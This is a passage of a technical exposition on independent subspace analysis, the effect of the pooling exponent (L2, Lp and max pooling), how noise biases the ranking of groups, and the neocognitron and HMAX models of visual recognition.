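Independent subspace analysis (ISA) learns phase-invariant units from separate photographs, without film or episodes. Hyvärinen and Hoyer presented it at a conference in 1999 and more fully in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features* (2000). They kept Kohonen's principle that the length of a projection is the value of an invariant feature, but replaced his competition between modules with a probability model of image patches.

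### From independent filters to independent groups

ISA extends an older method, independent component analysis (ICA). ICA looks for a square matrix of filters W whose responses to a patch, s = Wx, are statistically independent, so that knowing one response gives no information about the others. On natural images it finds filters that look like Gabor functions, but their responses are not independent. Lyu and Simoncelli (2009) note in *Nonlinear Extraction of Independent Components of Natural Images Using Radial Gaussianization* that the size of one filter's response predicts how widely the responses of a nearby filter vary.

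Two vertical filters a quarter of a cycle apart show how this happens. If a patch contains a vertical edge, at least one filter responds strongly, and the exact position of the edge determines which one and with what sign. Both responses are close to zero if the patch shows clear sky. Over many patches the two responses are uncorrelated, but their magnitudes tend to be large or small together.

Hyvärinen and Hoyer allow this kind of dependence inside groups. Before training, they divide the filters into groups of equal size. They assume that different groups are independent and that the probability density inside a group depends only on the norm of its responses. A density of this kind is *spherical*, because all points at the same distance from zero are equally probable. If sⱼ(t) is the list of responses of group j to patch t, the log-likelihood of the filters given T patches is

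log L(W) = Σₜ Σⱼ log p(sⱼ(t)) + T log |det W|

The first term is high when the observed responses are probable under the model. The second stops the method from improving the first by simply shrinking all the filters. For the density inside a group, Hyvärinen and Hoyer chose

log p(s) = −α‖s‖ + β

where β makes the total probability 1 and α sets the scale. If a group has n filters whose responses each have a variance of 1, α works out at √(n + 1). The density is sparse: compared with a bell curve of the same variance, it gives more probability to norms near zero and to very large ones.

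It also makes the filter responses within a group depend on each other. Suppose the first response in a pair is 0. Raising the second from 0 to 1 then raises the norm from 0 to 1, which lowers the log-probability by α. If the first response is 5, the same change raises the norm only from 5 to 5.10 and lowers the log-probability by about 0.1α. A moderate second response is therefore much less surprising when the first is large, as with the two vertical filters.

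### Why the sum of norms favours quadrature pairs

The likelihood becomes simpler if the patches are whitened first. Whitening rescales the data so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two directions are correlated. Hyvärinen and Hoyer then keep the filters orthonormal, which makes |det W| equal to 1 and its logarithm 0. What remains is to minimize

Σₜ Σⱼ ‖sⱼ(t)‖

the sum of all projection norms. The squared norms for any one patch always add up to |x|², so the filters can only change how that energy is divided among the groups. Two groups with norms of 10 and 0 have the same total energy as two with norms of 7.07 each, but the sums are 10 and 14.14. The method therefore prefers filters that concentrate the energy of each patch in few groups.

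Suppose half the patches in a collection contain a vertical grating and half a horizontal one, all with amplitude 4 and random phase. If each group holds the quadrature pair for one orientation, every patch gives norms of 4 and 0, which sum to 4. If each group instead holds one vertical and one horizontal filter, a patch with phase φ gives norms of 4|cos φ| and 4|sin φ|, and their sum averages 16/π ≈ 5.09. The likelihood is therefore higher for the quadrature pairs. ISA distinguishes the two groupings because it adds up norms, and it does so without information about which patches belong together. Kohonen's rule adds up energies, so it doesn't distinguish them when an episode mixes the two gratings.

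### The learning rule

The gradient of the log-likelihood gives the change in filter wᵢ, which belongs to group j:

Δwᵢ ∝ −Σₜ x(t) · (wᵢ · x(t)) / ‖sⱼ(t)‖

After each step, W is replaced by (WWᵀ)^(−1/2) W, which makes the filters orthonormal again.

The factor x(t) sets the direction of the change, towards or away from the patch. The second factor is the filter's own response, and combined with the minus sign, it makes every patch push the filter towards a weaker response. The last factor divides this response by the norm of the group's responses, and the other filters in the group affect the change only through this norm. The result is the filter's share of the norm. In a group with responses (3, 4), the norm is 5, so the filter that responds with 3 has a share of 0.6. In a group of one, the share is always 1 or −1, and the rule is that of ordinary ICA with a sparse density.

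A rule that weakens every response can still produce selective filters. Suppose one group responds to a patch with (6, 8) and another with (0.6, 0.8). The shares are the same, so the rule alone would weaken both groups' responses by the same amount, which is a small part of the first response and a large part of the second. But restoring orthonormality keeps the total energy constant, so the first group gains the energy that the second loses. Groups come to respond strongly to a few patches and hardly at all to the rest.

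Since the likelihood depends only on the norms, ISA, like Kohonen's map, can identify a subspace but not a particular basis for it. In a four-dimensional subspace, the phases and exact positions of the individual filters therefore depend partly on where the algorithm stopped. The filters' common orientation and frequency do not vary in this way, because any mixture of filters with the same orientation and frequency keeps both.

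### Results from 50,000 patches

Hyvärinen and Hoyer trained the model on 50,000 patches of 16 by 16 pixels from photographs of natural scenes. They reduced each patch from 256 to 160 dimensions, which mainly removes the finest detail, and whitened the result. The main run had 40 subspaces of dimension 4, so 40 norms replaced 160 responses. Other runs used subspaces of dimension 2 and 8.

The filters in each subspace had almost the same orientation and frequency and lay close together, but their phases differed considerably. Hyvärinen and Hoyer tested each unit by finding the Gabor pattern that excited it most, then varying one property of the pattern at a time.

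| Property varied | Norm of the four responses | One filter of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Phase | changes little | swings between its maximum and zero |
| Position | falls off gradually | can drop to zero after a small shift |
| Orientation | falls off sharply | falls off about as sharply |

The pooled unit is therefore more tolerant than its filters of changes in phase and, to a lesser degree, position, but just as selective for orientation. Hubel and Wiesel described this pattern in complex cells.

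With two-dimensional subspaces, the filters formed approximate quadrature pairs, the two-filter unit that Adelson and Bergen had assumed. With four dimensions, the units tolerated larger shifts because the two extra dimensions can include filters whose windows lie slightly to one side.

Some of this result follows from the model's design. The model fixes the number of filters in a group, their assignment to it and the spherical density in advance, so each unit would have been a norm of four responses even if the patches had been pure noise. The norm alone also makes each unit insensitive to contrast reversal. But the model does not refer to orientation, frequency, position or phase. Four unrelated Gabor filters could also have formed a valid ISA subspace, and their norm would have varied with phase. The best groups share an orientation and a frequency and differ in phase because of the structure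 of natural images.

### Whether the responses are spherical

Lyu and Simoncelli tested the spherical density on photographs whose pixel values are proportional to light intensity. They took logarithms, subtracted the local average, and looked at pairs of the resulting values at various distances from each other. They made two artificial versions of each set of pairs. In one, they kept the length of each pair but gave it a random angle, which makes the density exactly spherical. In the other, they drew the two values separately, which makes them exactly independent.

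After an ICA step, neighbouring pairs looked much more like the spherical version. Their contours of equal probability were nearly circular, but the spacing did not fit a Gaussian bell curve. The pairs were therefore dependent, because only a Gaussian density is both spherical and independent. Pairs 32 pixels apart looked much more like the independent version. Lyu and Simoncelli credit Wegmann and Zetzsche (1990) with first finding the near-circular shape, in pairs of Gabor filters of different phase, the case most relevant to a quadrature pair.

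Larger blocks cannot be plotted, so for these they used kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. In a spherical density, it is the same along every direction. They measured it along at least several hundred thousand random directions for blocks of 3 by 3 to 15 by 15 pixels. The average matched that of the spherical version, but the values were somewhat more spread out, so the distribution of the blocks was close to spherical but not exactly spherical.

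ISA can learn only from this small departure from sphericity. If whitened patches were perfectly spherical, any four orthonormal filters would have the same distribution of norms, and a random group of filters would be as likely as a group of matched Gabor filters. *Natural Image Coding in V1* (2008), by Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge, compares ICA with a model that treats all the whitened responses as one spherical group. The spherical model, which ignores the orientation of the filters, fits natural images better.

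Sinz, Simoncelli and Bethge (2009), in *Hierarchical Modeling of Local Image Features through Lp-Nested Symmetric Distributions*, tested the assumptions of ISA. They generalised the norm to (Σ|yᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), which is the ordinary length at p = 2 and has contours stretched along the axes at smaller p. The best p was 2 for neighbouring filters and fell with distance towards about 0.8, the value they expected for independent filters. They also cite Hyvärinen and Köster's *Complex cell pooling and the statistics of natural images* (2007), which found an optimal p of about 2 within ISA subspaces. So the spherical density inside a group is a reasonable approximation, at least when its filters lie close together.

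The other assumption, that the groups are independent, did much worse. Sinz and colleagues fitted ISA to 100,000 patches of 8 by 8 pixels, repeated this with ten separate data sets, and measured log loss and dependence on new patches. Log loss measures how improbable the patches are under the model, so lower is better. Dependence, measured per dimension, is zero when the quantities are independent.

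| Subspaces | Filters in each | Log loss | Dependence within subspaces | Dependence between norms | Log loss with contrast gain control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 1.40 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.43 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.46 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.55 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 1.41 |

(One subspace in each row has a filter fewer, because the average brightness was removed.)

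The norms of different subspaces depended on each other more than the filters inside one subspace did, the reverse of what ISA assumes. The fit got worse as the number of subspaces grew, and a single group of all the filters scored 1.41, better than 16 groups of four. Contrast is a likely reason, because it varies widely between patches and scales the norms of all subspaces together.

Contrast gain control removes this shared factor by rescaling each patch according to its overall norm, much as divisive normalization does in models of the visual cortex. After gain control, the log loss was about the same for every number of subspaces, but the dependence between norms had dropped to zero and the dependence within subspaces to 0.03 or less. Ordinary ICA, which has no subspaces, also scored 1.41 on these data. For patches of this size, ISA therefore fits badly without gain control, and gain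 control removes nearly all the dependence that ISA could model.

This is strong evidence against ISA as a full description of small patches, but it bears less on the filters. Sinz and colleagues also fitted models that drop the assumption of independent groups, and their lowest-level groups still sorted filters by frequency and orientation. The results for 8 by 8 pixel patches also do not settle the question for the 16 by 16 patches of the original experiment. In preliminary results at the larger size, a single norm over the whole patch scored 1.45, against 1.39 for a model with nested groups, so grouping seems to become more useful as the area grows.

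### Learning the groups as well

One way to find out how much the fixed grouping contributed is to let the data choose it. Köster and Hyvärinen (2009), in *A Two-Layer Model of Natural Stimuli Estimated with Score Matching*, gave every pooled unit h an adjustable weight vₕᵢ for the square of every filter response:

log p(x) = −Σₕ √(Σᵢ vₕᵢ (wᵢ · x)² + 1) − log Z

Köster and Hyvärinen required the weights to be non-negative and fixed their sum for each unit. ISA is close to the special case in which each weight is either zero or a constant and no filter belongs to two groups.

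The difficulty is that Z, the constant that makes the total probability 1, changes with the weights and has no formula. *Score matching* avoids computing Z by comparing slopes. The slope ψ of log p with respect to the data does not contain Z, because Z is the same for every x. In one dimension, the method minimizes the average of dψ/dx + ½ψ² over the data. For a bell curve proportional to exp(−λx²/2), ψ is −λx and the average is −λ + ½λ²⟨x²⟩, where ⟨x²⟩ is the mean square of the data. The minimum is at λ = 1/⟨x²⟩, which is the correct answer.

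Köster and Hyvärinen first checked that the method could recover seven known three-dimensional subspaces from artificial data. They then trained it on 20,000 natural patches of 16 by 16 pixels, after contrast gain control, whitening and a reduction to 120 dimensions. Of the 14,400 possible connections between filters and pooled units, more than 10,000 ended up at or near zero. Each unit pooled a few filters with similar orientation, frequency and position but different phase. Nothing in the model required small groups, so this result supports the grouping that Hyvärinen and Hoyer had imposed.

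The units' phase invariance depended on the order of training. When the filters stayed fixed while the pooling weights were learned, the responses of even the most invariant tenth of the units varied by about 40% with phase. When both layers then learned together, the filters adapted to being pooled and the variation in this tenth almost vanished, while selectivity for position, orientation and frequency changed only slightly. Köster and Hyvärinen contrast this with a similar model by Osindero and colleagues (2006), which also produced units like complex cells but in which the order of training made little difference.

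The results also depend heavily on choices made in advance. When the sum of squared weights was held constant instead of the plain sum, the units split into two populations, one of which pooled more widely and lost some selectivity for position. Allowing negative weights and changing the two nonlinear functions altered the outcome more. In one version, units combined a pair of filters with opposite weights, which amounts to a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b), a product of two linear responses. In another, units had a few strong positive inputs and many weak negative ones, resembling gain control. Köster and Hyvärinen saw no principled way to choose between these nonlinear functions, and preferred the non-negative model because it agrees with physiology. This choice makes the model weaker evidence that image statistics alone lead to complex cells.

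The non-negative model gave similar results on speech. From 16-millisecond windows of sound, it learned to pool filters with similar frequencies and slightly different timing, sometimes with as few as three filters in a pool. Pooling over phase therefore seems to suit other signals with oscillating parts.

In *Emergence of complex cell properties by learning to generalize in natural scenes*, Karklin and Lewicki (2009) instead used the second-layer units to describe the probability distribution from which a patch probably came. The model treats each patch as a draw from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. Each unit's activity widens this distribution along some directions and narrows it along others. Two patches that show the same kind of edge at different phases can come from the same distribution, and then the units respond to them alike.

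Trained on natural images, the model learned a compact set of such changes of shape, and its units showed a wide range of properties of cortical cells, including complex cells' insensitivity to phase. An earlier model by Karklin and Lewicki (2005) had found mostly broad features. According to Köster and Hyvärinen, about half of that model's units drew on a large fraction of all the filters and did not simply pool those of one orientation and frequency. Learning the second layer therefore doesn't always produce small subspaces. Because a cloud centred on zero gives x and −x the same probability, insensitivity to contrast reversal was built into the 2009 model, as it was into ISA, but the model had to learn insensitivity to phase from the images.

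## L2, Lp and max pooling compared

The units so far combine their responses by summing squares, but this is only one way to pool. Many vision systems add up the absolute responses or keep only the largest one. All three belong to a family with one adjustable number p, called the exponent or order:

‖s‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |sᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the sum of absolute values and at p = 2 the ordinary length, or L2 norm. As p grows, the largest response dominates the sum, and in the limit the result is the maximum. A common variant divides by the number of responses N before taking the root:

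((1/N) Σᵢ |sᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

This version gives the average at p = 1 and the root mean square at p = 2. Like the first version, it approaches the maximum as p goes to infinity. If all N responses equal r, it returns r for any group size, while the first version returns N^(1/p) · r.

### Only L2 ignores the basis

In the four-pixel row, turning the basis by 45 degrees changed the responses from (3, 4) to about (4.95, 0.71). The table gives the pooled values.

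| Exponent | Original basis | Turned basis |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 7 | 5.66 |
| p = 2 | 5 | 5 |
| p = 4 | 4.28 | 4.95 |
| maximum | 4 | 4.95 |

L2 is the only Lp norm that does not depend on which orthonormal basis of the subspace the filters form. An input of length 1 that lies along the first of two filters gives the responses (1, 0), whose norm is 1 for every p. Rotating the basis by 45 degrees changes the responses to (0.71, 0.71) in absolute value, and the norm becomes 2^(1/p − 1/2), which equals 1 only if p = 2. The norm is larger in bases that spread the input over several filters if p is below 2, and in bases that concentrate it in one filter if p is above 2.

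A drifting grating of amplitude A and phase φ gives the responses A cos φ and A sin φ in a quadrature pair. Their L2 norm is always A, but the sum of their absolute values varies between A and 1.41A, and the larger absolute value varies between 0.71A and A, both four times per cycle. Adding filters reduces this variation. With n filters spread evenly over half a cycle, the largest absolute response never falls below cos(90°/n) times A, which is 0.92A for four filters and 0.98A for eight. Max pooling can therefore be nearly phase-invariant, but it needs more than the two filters that L2 needs.

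L2 also loses its special status if the filters are not orthonormal. Gulcehre, Cho and colleagues (2013), in *Learned-Norm Pooling for Deep Feedforward and Recurrent Neural Networks*, note that inputs with the same L2-pooled value then lie on an ellipse instead of a circle.

### Filters as separate alternatives

Depending on the basis is a fault if the basis is arbitrary, but often the basis is not arbitrary. Suppose a network applies one edge filter at four neighbouring positions to detect whether there is an edge at any of them. The responses (4, 0, 0, 0) mean a clear edge at the first position. The responses (2, 2, 2, 2) mean a faint match everywhere, perhaps from a texture. Both lists have an L2 norm of 4. The maximum is larger for the clear edge (4 against 2), while the sum is larger for the faint match (8 against 4).

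A change of basis can turn (2, 2, 2, 2) into (4, 0, 0, 0), since half the sum of the four responses is a valid coordinate, but that coordinate doesn't represent an edge at any position. Each filter here is a separate hypothesis about where the edge is, and the maximum measures how well the best one fits. This is why models such as HMAX use max pooling to tolerate changes of position. L2 pooling suits a group of filters whose mixtures are also meaningful, such as a quadrature pair, where a mixture is the same wave at another phase.

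### Average and maximum for rare features

Boureau, Ponce and LeCun (2010), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Feature Pooling in Visual Recognition*, asked when taking the average or the maximum makes two classes of image easier to tell apart. Both are real options here because each pool contains one feature at many positions. The recognition systems they studied describe each small patch of an image by the most similar entry in a codebook, a fixed list of k typical patches called codewords. Each codeword then has a list of zeros and ones showing where it occurs in the image.

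In their model, the codeword occurs at each of P positions independently, with probability α₁ in images of the first class and α₂ in images of the second. The average over the pool has

mean α and variance α(1 − α)/P

and the maximum, which is 1 if the codeword occurs anywhere, has

mean 1 − (1 − α)ᴾ and variance [1 − (1 − α)ᴾ](1 − α)ᴾ

They measure separability as the distance between the two class means divided by the sum of the two standard deviations. For the average, the distance is always |α₁ − α₂| and the standard deviations shrink as 1/√P, so separability grows as √P and a larger pool is always better. For the maximum, the distance is

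φ(P) = |(1 − α₂)ᴾ − (1 − α₁)ᴾ|

which first rises and then falls. In a very small pool the codeword is usually missing from both classes, and in a very large one it is almost certain to occur in both. The standard deviation also peaks in between, at 0.5, when the codeword is as likely to occur in the pool as not. For α = 1% this happens at P = 69.

The table applies these formulas to two pairs of probabilities that Boureau and colleagues plotted.

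| Pool size | 1% and 0.5%, average | 1% and 0.5%, maximum | 1% and 0.01%, average | 1% and 0.01%, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| 650 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 2.31 | 3.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 2.86 | 3.02 |
| 3,000 | 1.61 | 0.00 | 4.95 | 1.69 |

For the first pair, the average is better at every pool size. For the second, the maximum is better over a wide range of pool sizes, because a pool of several hundred positions nearly always contains the codeword in one class and rarely in the other. This range depends on 1/α and doubles if both probabilities halve.

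Max pooling should therefore work best for features that are rarely active, and a pool that covers every available position may be too large. The best pool size should also grow with the codebook size, because each of k codewords occurs at only 1/k of the positions on average.

### What the image experiments found

Boureau and colleagues tested the predictions on photographs of 15 kinds of scene and on Caltech-101, a collection of 101 kinds of object. They trained a linear classifier on 100 images per class for the scenes and 30 for the objects, and averaged the results over ten random splits into training and test images. They also tried a smoothed maximum, 1 − (1 − a)ᴾ, where a is the average over all positions. This is the expected maximum of P random draws, and P can be set higher than the number of positions. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly with 256 codewords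 and one pool size for the whole image.

| Pooling | Objects, P = 1,024 | Objects, P = 512 | Objects, P = 256 | Scenes, P = 1,024 | Scenes, P = 512 | Scenes, P = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 32.4 | 31.3 | 28.6 | 69.8 | 68.7 | 66.3 |
| Maximum | 31.7 | 32.7 | 30.4 | 63.5 | 64.8 | 64.3 |
| Smoothed maximum | 37.9 | 40.5 | 42.0 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 72.6 |

As predicted, the average got worse with fewer samples, while the maximum did slightly better at 512 than at 1,024. That gain is only about one percentage point, and for the objects it is no larger than the spread between splits. The smoothed maximum provides much stronger evidence, since its best result beat the best result of the other two methods by 9.3 points on the objects and 2.8 on the scenes. The best pool size also increased as the codebook grew.

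The smoothed maximum enlarges the differences between rare features and shrinks those between common ones. With P = 256, averages of 0.5% and 1% become 0.72 and 0.92, while anything above 5% becomes almost 1. Raising p has a similar effect on zeros and ones, because their averaged norm is a^(1/p), where a is the fraction of ones. A fraction of 1% gives 0.01 at p = 1, 0.1 at p = 2 and 0.32 at p = 4. Part of the advantage of max pooling may therefore come from rescaling the average and have little to do with selecting the largest value.

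The advantage shrinks in a stronger system. With a three-level pyramid, which pools over the whole image and again over the cells of finer grids, plain max pooling reached 67.5% on the objects with 256 codewords, and smoothing raised this to 68.6%. The gains at the other codebook sizes were also about one point or less, though consistent across individual runs.

The theory is less successful for features with graded strengths. Boureau and colleagues modelled the strengths by an exponential distribution with mean m, in which weak values are common and strong ones rare. The maximum of P such values has mean m(1 + ½ + … + 1/P), which grows roughly as log P, and its standard deviation never exceeds 1.28m. If the two classes have means of 1 and 2, a pool of 100 gives a separability of 1.35 for the maximum and 3.33 for the average, so the average should perform better. In fact, the maximum performed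 better on the objects, and on the scenes the two became equal when the largest codebook, of 1,024 codewords, was used.

They suggest a possible reason. Most strengths are exactly zero, and the share of zeros varies from image to image, which may blur the average more than the maximum. Neighbouring patches are also strongly correlated, contrary to the model, so averaging over 100 of them removes less noise than the formula predicts. The choice between average and maximum thus depends on the statistics of the features, and the best setting often lies between the two.

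### Choosing or learning the exponent

An exponent between 1 and infinity is one way to get such an intermediate setting. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to House Numbers Digit Classification*, Sermanet, Chintala and LeCun (2012) trained a network to read digits in street photographs, separately with each of eight exponents. Their pooling also weighted nearby responses by a bell curve. The error rates on 6,000 validation images were 5.62% at p = 2, 5.64% at p = 4 and 5.61% at p = 12, compared with 7.57% for the maximum.

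The three best results differ by about two images, so they don't show which exponent is best. On the test set, accuracy was 94.33% at p = 2, 94.85% at p = 4 and 94.76% at p = 12, compared with 90.75% with average pooling. Avoiding both extremes mattered much more than the exact value of p.

Gulcehre and colleagues give each unit its own exponent p, which the network learns along with the weights. To keep p above 1, they write it as 1 + log(1 + e^ρ) and train ρ, which can take any value. Each unit also subtracts a learned centre from every response before pooling. Inputs with the same pooled value then form a closed curve around the centre, an ellipse at p = 2 and nearly a parallelogram at large p, so one unit can produce a curved boundary between classes. On an artificial problem whose boundary had varying curvature, three units reached zero training error in all ten runs. With two units,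 at least one run succeeded when p was learned, but none did when p was fixed at 2.

The exponents all started near 3, and training moved their mean to 3.44 on handwritten digits (MNIST), 2.04 on the Toronto Face Database and 5.81 on Pentomino, an artificial task with block shapes. Gulcehre and colleagues conclude that the best exponent depends on the data. But five other networks they trained on MNIST reached a mean of 2.16, so the learned exponent also depends on the network and its settings.

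Learning the exponents improved accuracy only slightly where its effect was isolated. On the face images, fixing every exponent at 2 raised the error from 20.75% to about 21%. The full networks reached 99.03% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 99.06% for a network of maxout units, which output the largest of several linear responses.

The subspace dictionaries used in interpretability in 2026 do not learn the exponent. Fel and colleagues rank blocks by their L2 norms, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) keeps the groups with the largest L2 norms. They use L2 because it does not change when the basis inside a block is rotated, not because it is more accurate. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) points out that this rotation, with a matching rotation of the encoder,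 also leaves the reconstruction unchanged. With another exponent, the ranking of the blocks would therefore depend on which of these equivalent bases training happened to reach.

### Noise makes large groups look active

Noise increases the norm of every group, and increases it more for larger groups. This causes a problem when ranking groups by their norms, but not when working within a single group.

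Suppose an input contains nothing but noise, with standard deviation σ in every direction and no correlation between directions. Each of a group's n orthonormal filters then gives a random response with variance σ², so the mean energy is nσ². For the mean length, assume that the noise follows a Gaussian bell curve. The probability density of a response vector falls with its length r as e^(−r²/2σ²), while the set of vectors with that length, a sphere in n dimensions, grows as rⁿ⁻¹. The length therefore has a density proportional to

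rⁿ⁻¹ e^(−r²/2σ²)

Set σ = 1 and write Iₙ for the integral of rⁿ e^(−r²/2) from zero to infinity. The mean length is then Iₙ/Iₙ₋₁. The first two integrals are I₀ = √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 and I₁ = 1, and integration by parts gives the rest through Iₙ = (n − 1)Iₙ₋₂, so I₂ ≈ 1.25 and I₃ = 2. The mean length is

- I₁/I₀ ≈ 0.80 in one dimension,
- I₂/I₁ ≈ 1.25 in two,
- I₃/I₂ ≈ 1.60 in three.

The other norms have the same bias to different degrees. The table gives the mean pooled value of pure noise in units of σ.

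| Filters in the group | Sum of absolute values | L2 norm | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 2.39 | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| 16 | 12.77 | 3.94 | 2.08 |

If a three-dimensional group and a one-dimensional group both contain only noise, the three-dimensional group has the larger L2 output about 82% of the time. A signal of length A in an n-dimensional group raises the mean energy from nσ² to A² + nσ². A three-dimensional group with only noise therefore has the same mean energy, 3σ², as a one-dimensional group with a signal of length 1.41σ. This bias is small for strong signals, because noise lengthens the projection by only about (n − 1)σ²/(2A), which is 1% of A when A = 10σ and n = 3.

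### Dividing by the square root of the dimension

The correction is to divide each norm by √n, which turns the L2 norm into its averaged version. Every empty group then has the same mean energy, σ². Comparisons between inputs within one group don't change, because the divisor is constant, so the correction matters only when groups compete.

The division also shrinks the signal. If a signal of length 3σ lies in a group of n dimensions, the mean energy after the correction is 9σ²/n + σ². In one dimension this is 10σ², ten times the value for an empty group. In three dimensions it is 4σ², and in sixteen it is 1.56σ². A weak signal along one direction of a large group can therefore be lost in the ranking, while a signal whose energy grows in proportion to the number of dimensions keeps its rank.

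Dividing the length by √n gives empty groups equal mean energies, but it favours small groups when many compete for a few places. The winners have extreme values, which are rarer when the squared length is averaged over more dimensions. After the division, a one-dimensional group exceeds 2σ by chance 4.6% of the time, a two-dimensional group 1.8% and a three-dimensional group 0.7%. The correction thus reverses the original bias towards large groups, in line with what Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) observed in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* when they mixed blocks of different sizes in one dictionary.

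A different correction gives each group size its own threshold, chosen so that noise exceeds it equally often. If noise is to exceed the threshold 1% of the time, the threshold is 2.58σ in one dimension, 3.03σ in two, 3.37σ in three and 5.66σ in sixteen. The threshold roughly doubles from one dimension to sixteen, whereas √n quadruples.

Statisticians face the same choice when they select groups of explanatory variables in a regression. The usual method, the group lasso, penalizes each group's norm in proportion to the square root of the group's size. *Group SLOPE* (Brzyski, Gossmann and colleagues, 2016) instead derives the penalties from the distribution of the noise length. It ranks the groups and penalizes the strongest most heavily. With 1,000 groups of three dimensions and a target of 10% false discoveries, the penalty is 4.59σ for the strongest group and 3.37σ for the hundredth. If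 the groups differ in size, the method uses the largest penalty that any size requires.

Brzyski and colleagues prove that, when groups are mutually orthogonal, the expected share of selected groups that have no real effect stays below the target. The proof does not directly apply to a learned dictionary, which usually has many more directions than the space has dimensions, so its groups cannot all be orthogonal. A strong signal in one group then leaks into others, and unlike the noise in these calculations, this leakage may not have the same variance in every direction.

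## Alternating selectivity and pooling in the neocognitron and HMAX

Pooling over a wide area makes a feature detector tolerant of changes in position but discards the arrangement of the features. A capital T and a capital L each consist of one horizontal and one vertical bar. A system that takes the largest horizontal-bar response in the whole image, and does the same for vertical bars, gets the same two numbers for both letters. Changing the pooling exponent would not separate them. Pooling over a small area distinguishes the letters but tolerates only small shifts.

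Layered networks preserve the rough arrangement of features by pooling in small steps. The first layer detects simple features, and the second pools each feature over a small area. A third layer then detects combinations of the pooled features, such as a horizontal bar roughly above a vertical one in the letter T, and a fourth pools those combinations over a larger area. The network therefore detects how the bars are arranged before it discards the letter's position.

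### The neocognitron

Fukushima (1980) built a network of this kind in *Neocognitron*. Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy ran from simple and complex cells to two orders of "hypercomplex" cells, which respond to more complicated features. Fukushima assumed that the same structure continues in higher stages. His S-cells, modelled on simple cells, match patterns, and his C-cells, modelled on complex cells, pool over position. The cells of each layer are grouped into planes, and all the cells in a plane apply the same weights at different positions, as in today's convolutional networks.

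| Layer | Size | Inputs to each cell |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 16 × 16 | |
| S1 | 24 planes of 16 × 16 | 5 × 5 pixels |
| C1 | 24 planes of 10 × 10 | 5 × 5 cells of one S1 plane |
| S2 | 24 planes of 8 × 8 | 5 × 5 cells in every C1 plane |
| C2 | 24 planes of 6 × 6 | 5 × 5 cells of one S2 plane |
| S3 | 24 planes of 2 × 2 | 5 × 5 cells in every C2 plane |
| C3 | 24 single cells | 2 × 2 cells of one S3 plane |

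An S-cell weighs its excitation, a weighted sum of its inputs, against inhibition proportional to the length of the input vector. Learning a pattern p adds a multiple of p to the excitatory weights, and half that multiple of |p| to the inhibitory weight. If a cell has learned only p, and its small starting weights are negligible, Fukushima's equations reduce to a simple rule. The cell responds to an input x when

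p · x / (|p| |x|) > r/(1 + r)

where r sets the strength of the inhibition, and the dot product and lengths give more weight to inputs near the centre. The left side is the cosine of the angle between the input and the stored pattern. Fukushima used r = 4 in the first stage and 1.5 in the other two, so the thresholds are 0.8 and 0.6.

Suppose a first-stage cell has learned a line of five pixels, and we ignore the extra weight at the centre. If one pixel is missing, the cosine is 4/(√5 · √4) ≈ 0.89 and the cell still responds. If the line is complete but the patch also contains four stray pixels, the cosine is 5/(√5 · √9) ≈ 0.75 and the cell does not respond. The inhibition therefore makes the cell sensitive to extra pixels as well as missing ones.

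A C-cell sums the outputs of neighbouring S-cells in one plane, and the sum saturates. If we ignore a further inhibitory term, a total input y gives the output y/(0.5 + y). One S-cell with an output of 1 produces 0.67, and a second raises this only to 0.80. One strong response anywhere in the area therefore produces most of the C-cell's maximum output, and when the pattern moves a little, another S-cell responds and keeps the C-cell active.

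Fukushima illustrates the sequence with the letter A. First-stage cells detect its peak and the two junctions where the crossbar meets the sides. A second-stage cell responds if these three parts appear in roughly the right places, but not if they are too far apart. The permitted displacement grows from stage to stage. The network can still recognize a distorted A whose upper and lower parts match the stored letter at different positions.

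The network learns without labels. Each time a pattern is presented, S-cells that receive input from about the same place but belong to different planes compete, and the one with the largest output becomes a candidate to learn. At most one candidate per plane then strengthens its weights, and all the other cells in the plane receive the same change. This copying builds in the tolerance to shifts. Kohonen's map needs episodes of moving patterns to learn this tolerance, but Fukushima notes that his network generally learns more easily if the patterns stay in one place.

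Fukushima trained the neocognitron on the digits 0 to 4 at random positions and showed it each digit 20 times. Afterwards each digit activated exactly one of the 24 final C-cells, wherever it appeared, and no cell responded to two digits. The network also recognized digits with changed size, distorted strokes, missing parts or noise. Fukushima gives no error rate for a larger test set. A second network learned to separate X, Y, T and Z, which share several strokes. With all ten digits, training succeeded only if he carefully adjusted the parameters and the order of presentation. He blamed the small number of planes, but his computer had too little memory to test this.

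### HMAX and the argument for the maximum

Riesenhuber and Poggio's model of 1999, known as HMAX, keeps Fukushima's alternation but replaces the saturating sum with a maximum. It is a model of object recognition in the primate brain, and in its basic version it has five layers:

- S1 applies edge filters at four orientations and twelve sizes to an image of 160 by 160 pixels, which represents 5 degrees of the visual field. It takes the absolute value of each response.
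- C1 takes the maximum over filters of one orientation, across 8 by 8 pixels and all twelve sizes.
- S2 combines two C1 units with different orientations at the same place. Its output is highest when both are fully active.
- C2 takes the maximum for each feature over a much larger area. It has ten units, six for the pairs of orientations and four for single orientations.
- The top units each store the C2 activity that one view of an object produces, and respond less as the current activity departs from it.

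HMAX pools with a maximum to limit the effect of clutter. Suppose a vertical bar gives a response of 8 at one position, and an unrelated object gives 3 at another. The sum is 11 and the L2 norm is √(64 + 9) ≈ 8.5, but the maximum is 8, the same as without the second object. Size creates a similar problem. If an object grows until it excites nine inputs instead of four, each with a response of 1, the sum increases from 4 to 9 and the L2 norm from 2 to 3, while the maximum stays at 1.

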